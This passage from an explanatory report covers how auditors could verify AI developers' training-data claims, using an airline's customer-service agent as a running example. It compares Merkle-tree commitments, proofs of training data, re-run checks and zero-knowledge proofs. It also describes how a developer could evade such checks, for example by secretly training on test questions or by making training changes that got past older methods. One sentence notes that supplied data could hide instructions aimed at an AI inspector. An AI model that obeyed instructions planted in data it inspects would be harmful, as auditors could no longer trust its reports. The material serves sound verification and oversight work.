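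Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define the criteria, not just confirm a company's choices, and should protect the criteria against gaming. An auditor could approve the airline's cells and exclusions before the count. After any later change, the auditor could require figures for both the old and new cells. The auditor could also keep one dimension secret, such as attachments, and examine it only after the airline had published its figure. This would work once, because the airline would collect conversations with attachments for the next audit, but collecting them would improve its data.

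### Four kinds of claim

The airline's table combines claims about the contents of the data, the limits of the deployment, the agent's behaviour and the process for finding gaps. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim about | Example | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus contents | 2,052 of 2,160 cells have at least 30 checked examples | Someone who can see the data, or a proof about them | Whether the agent learned the right behaviour |
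| A bounded deployment | The agent handles only the listed cells and passes everything else to staff | An auditor with the logs and a test account | Whether it handles the listed cells well |
| Behaviour on held-out situations | The agent passed 970 of 1,000 tests written after training ended | Anyone with access to the agent | Situations unlike the tests |
| Process | Staff found 60 new types of request this quarter and added data for 50 | An auditor with the company's records | Gaps that nobody has found |

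A claim about what the corpus contains comes closest to what Article 10 of the AI Act requires. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check and the least useful for predicting behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on two datasets with the same situations and the same right actions could leave very different amounts of misbehaviour.

An auditor can test a claim about a bounded deployment by sending the agent requests from outside the list and counting how many it tries to handle. The auditor also needs the logs, because customers will think of requests that the auditor didn't.

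An outsider can check a claim about how the agent behaves in held-out situations without access to the training data, as long as the airline freezes the model before the outsider writes the tests. The outsider does need the data to show that those situations were new to the agent.

Process claims are the easiest to make for a system whose uses keep changing, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the airline's staff reviewed 4,000 requests in one quarter and found 60 new types, then reviewed 1,000 in the next and found 20. The number of new types fell by two-thirds, but the number per 1,000 requests rose from 15 to 20. The airline therefore has to report how many requests it reviewed as well as how many new types it found. An auditor could also plant a few unusual requests in the logs and check whether the staff noticed them.

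### What an auditor needs to see

The airline could show the consumer organisation its conversations with personal details removed. When a developer keeps its training data secret, checking a coverage claim depends on auditors who see the data in confidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is the second level, where auditors have more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. At the levels available now, an auditor who counts the examples in a dataset still partly has to take the company's word that it trained the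 model on that dataset.

More access also brings more risk. Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to a company's records, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) warns that wider access to model weights or training pipelines could enable catastrophic misuse. With restricted access, auditors can assess what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. For example, they might confirm that the developer's policy requires 30 examples per cell but be unable to inspect the examples in any cell.

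A trusted AI system could also read the data and report only the counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such systems were one to four years away and would need to resist manipulation better. Manipulation is a serious concern when the audited company supplies the data, because a training conversation could contain instructions addressed to the inspecting model.

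### Committing to a dataset

A developer can commit to a dataset without publishing it by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files with the same code.

Suppose the airline now claims full coverage with 64,800 conversations. It hashes each conversation into a short code, joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Publishing the final code commits the airline to every conversation without revealing any of them. If an auditor asks for a conversation, the airline supplies the conversation and the 16 neighbouring codes along its path to the top of the tree. The auditor recalculates the path and checks that it ends in the published code.

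This makes spot checks possible. The airline commits to its data and to the cell it has assigned to each conversation, and then the auditor draws cells at random. If the examples in 108 of the 2,160 cells (5%) were worthless, an auditor who opened 59 cells would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad cells. The auditor would read 1,770 conversations instead of 64,800.

The commitment shows that the airline hasn't changed the dataset since publishing the code, but not that the airline trained on it. The airline could have trained on 61,560 conversations, noticed the 108 gaps, and added 3,240 conversations to the file before committing to it.

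### Proving which data produced a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of model weights. Repeating the whole training run would take far too much computation, so the paper combines several checks that take less. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

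One check fixes the order of the data. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples, and a computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the examples, $r$ is a random number the developer picks, and $\|$ means joining codes end to end. Changing one word in one example changes the seed and therefore the entire order. If a developer invented a dataset afterwards, its order wouldn't match the checkpoints.

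Another check uses a model's short-lived memory of recent examples. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held back}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error on the example and $\bar{L}$ its average error on text held back from training. This score is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example, then slowly falls. If the examples from some stretch of training show no such peak, the developer probably didn't use them there. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the examples.

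Finally, the verifier re-runs a few stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights. The two new checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, but re-running stretches of training takes additional computation and requires suitable hardware.

For coverage, the main worry is that a developer will claim examples it didn't use. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the memory check could detect when 5% of the data had been left out of a stretch of training. The airline's 3,240 extra conversations are also 5% of its data, so the check might expose them, although Choi and colleagues tested pre-training, not a small fine-tuning run. The check would almost certainly miss a single false cell, which has 30 conversations, less than 0.05% of the data.

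Undeclared examples are harder to find, since the verifier can't test for memory of data it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one of 18 stretches of training, the memory check did not detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the stretch revealed the difference. A modest addition in only a few stretches could escape both checks. This matters for claims about held-out behaviour, because a developer could secretly train on the test questions.

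The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model makes those attempts during training, so nobody can calculate a seed from them in advance. If the airline's agent learned to handle payment timeouts in a practice environment, the method couldn't verify that part of its training.

### Re-running steps

Several newer methods rely more on re-running. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even an honest run may not match the auditor's repetition exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders. The order can change the total because computers round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,010.

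*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removes the discrepancy by fixing the order of every operation. The team trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result down to the last digit. No one person could repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software. It also requires fully open data, and the company behind it could afford only a tenth or less of the training data that a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, received.

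In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tolerate the discrepancy instead. Their method is for a company that hires a provider to fine-tune a model. They first measure how much honest runs differ between processors. After the provider has committed to its records, a committee re-runs randomly chosen stretches of the training and rejects any that differ by more than that amount. The checks added 14.3% to the computation. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also saves storage, because the trainer keeps only the stretches drawn for checking.

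Su and colleagues also attacked three older methods, including one by Choi and colleagues, with small changes to training that altered chosen predictions while hardly affecting benchmark scores. The attack got past each older method in at least one setting, but never past OVIG. But OVIG's guarantee covers only deviations that visibly change the training updates, and it depends on an honest majority of the committee. OVIG also doesn't keep the data private when the committee re-runs a stretch of training.

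Another method records the whole training run. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), software signs an entry for every training update, with hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The entries are linked in a chain, which breaks if anyone alters an old one. The software also re-runs a random 1% of updates. For a model with two billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times as long. Outsiders can ask whether the training data included a particular text, and the method reliably detected added data that the 2023 method missed.

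Random re-runs are still unlikely to catch a lie about a small amount of data. Suppose the airline trains on its 64,800 conversations in about 1,000 updates. Leaving out the 30 conversations of one cell would affect at most 30 updates, so the chance of re-running an affected update would be at most 26%. Leaving out all 3,240 extra conversations would affect nearly every update, so re-runs would almost certainly reveal it. An overall figure of 95% or 100% is therefore easier to verify than the contents of any one cell, unless the auditor chooses which updates to re-run.

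Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to two billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. Their system also relies, for speed, on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and they assume the trainer can't forge or modify that program.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI. The developer commits to the data and weights, then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. The verifier sends random challenges that the developer can answer consistently only if the equations hold. Checking a sum of a billion terms, for instance, takes about 30 rounds of challenges, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing them all.

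Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow because the developer has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters involves about 2.9 terabytes of these values. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. That is feasible for the airline, but only because it is fine-tuning an existing model and changing a small part of it. Xia and colleagues also list a system that proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds, but its model size is not reported.

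The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest language model tested | Added cost | Who has to see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation, plus re-runs | The verifier |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | About five times slower | Everyone |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Depends on what the trainer discloses |
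| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, from Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step | Nobody but the developer |

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a zero-knowledge proof, or the program that checks it, reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

A developer can prove how a model scores on a test instead of proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, they estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof by adding up the times for the main operations. At 50 seconds each, the airline's 648,000 tests would take 375 days on one processor, or about four days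 on 100.

This method only partly supports a claim about held-out behaviour, because it scores how well a model predicts given texts and doesn't measure how an agent works through a task with tools. It also doesn't show which data the developer used, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training.

A proof that hides the data also doesn't show an outsider whether the data are any good. The airline could commit to 64,800 badly labelled conversations and still prove that it trained on all of them. *ZKPROV* (2025) handles this by having an authority certify the dataset. Each of the model's answers then comes with a proof linking it to that dataset. The authority could be the auditor who opened the 59 cells.

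The airline could instead prove that an agreed classifier had sorted every conversation into its cell. At 50 seconds per conversation, this would take about 38 days on one processor. Doing the same for Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens, split into 512-token pieces, would take more than 18,000 years of processor time. For now, an outsider who wants a count of a large pre-training corpus needs either access to the corpus or an auditor who has it.
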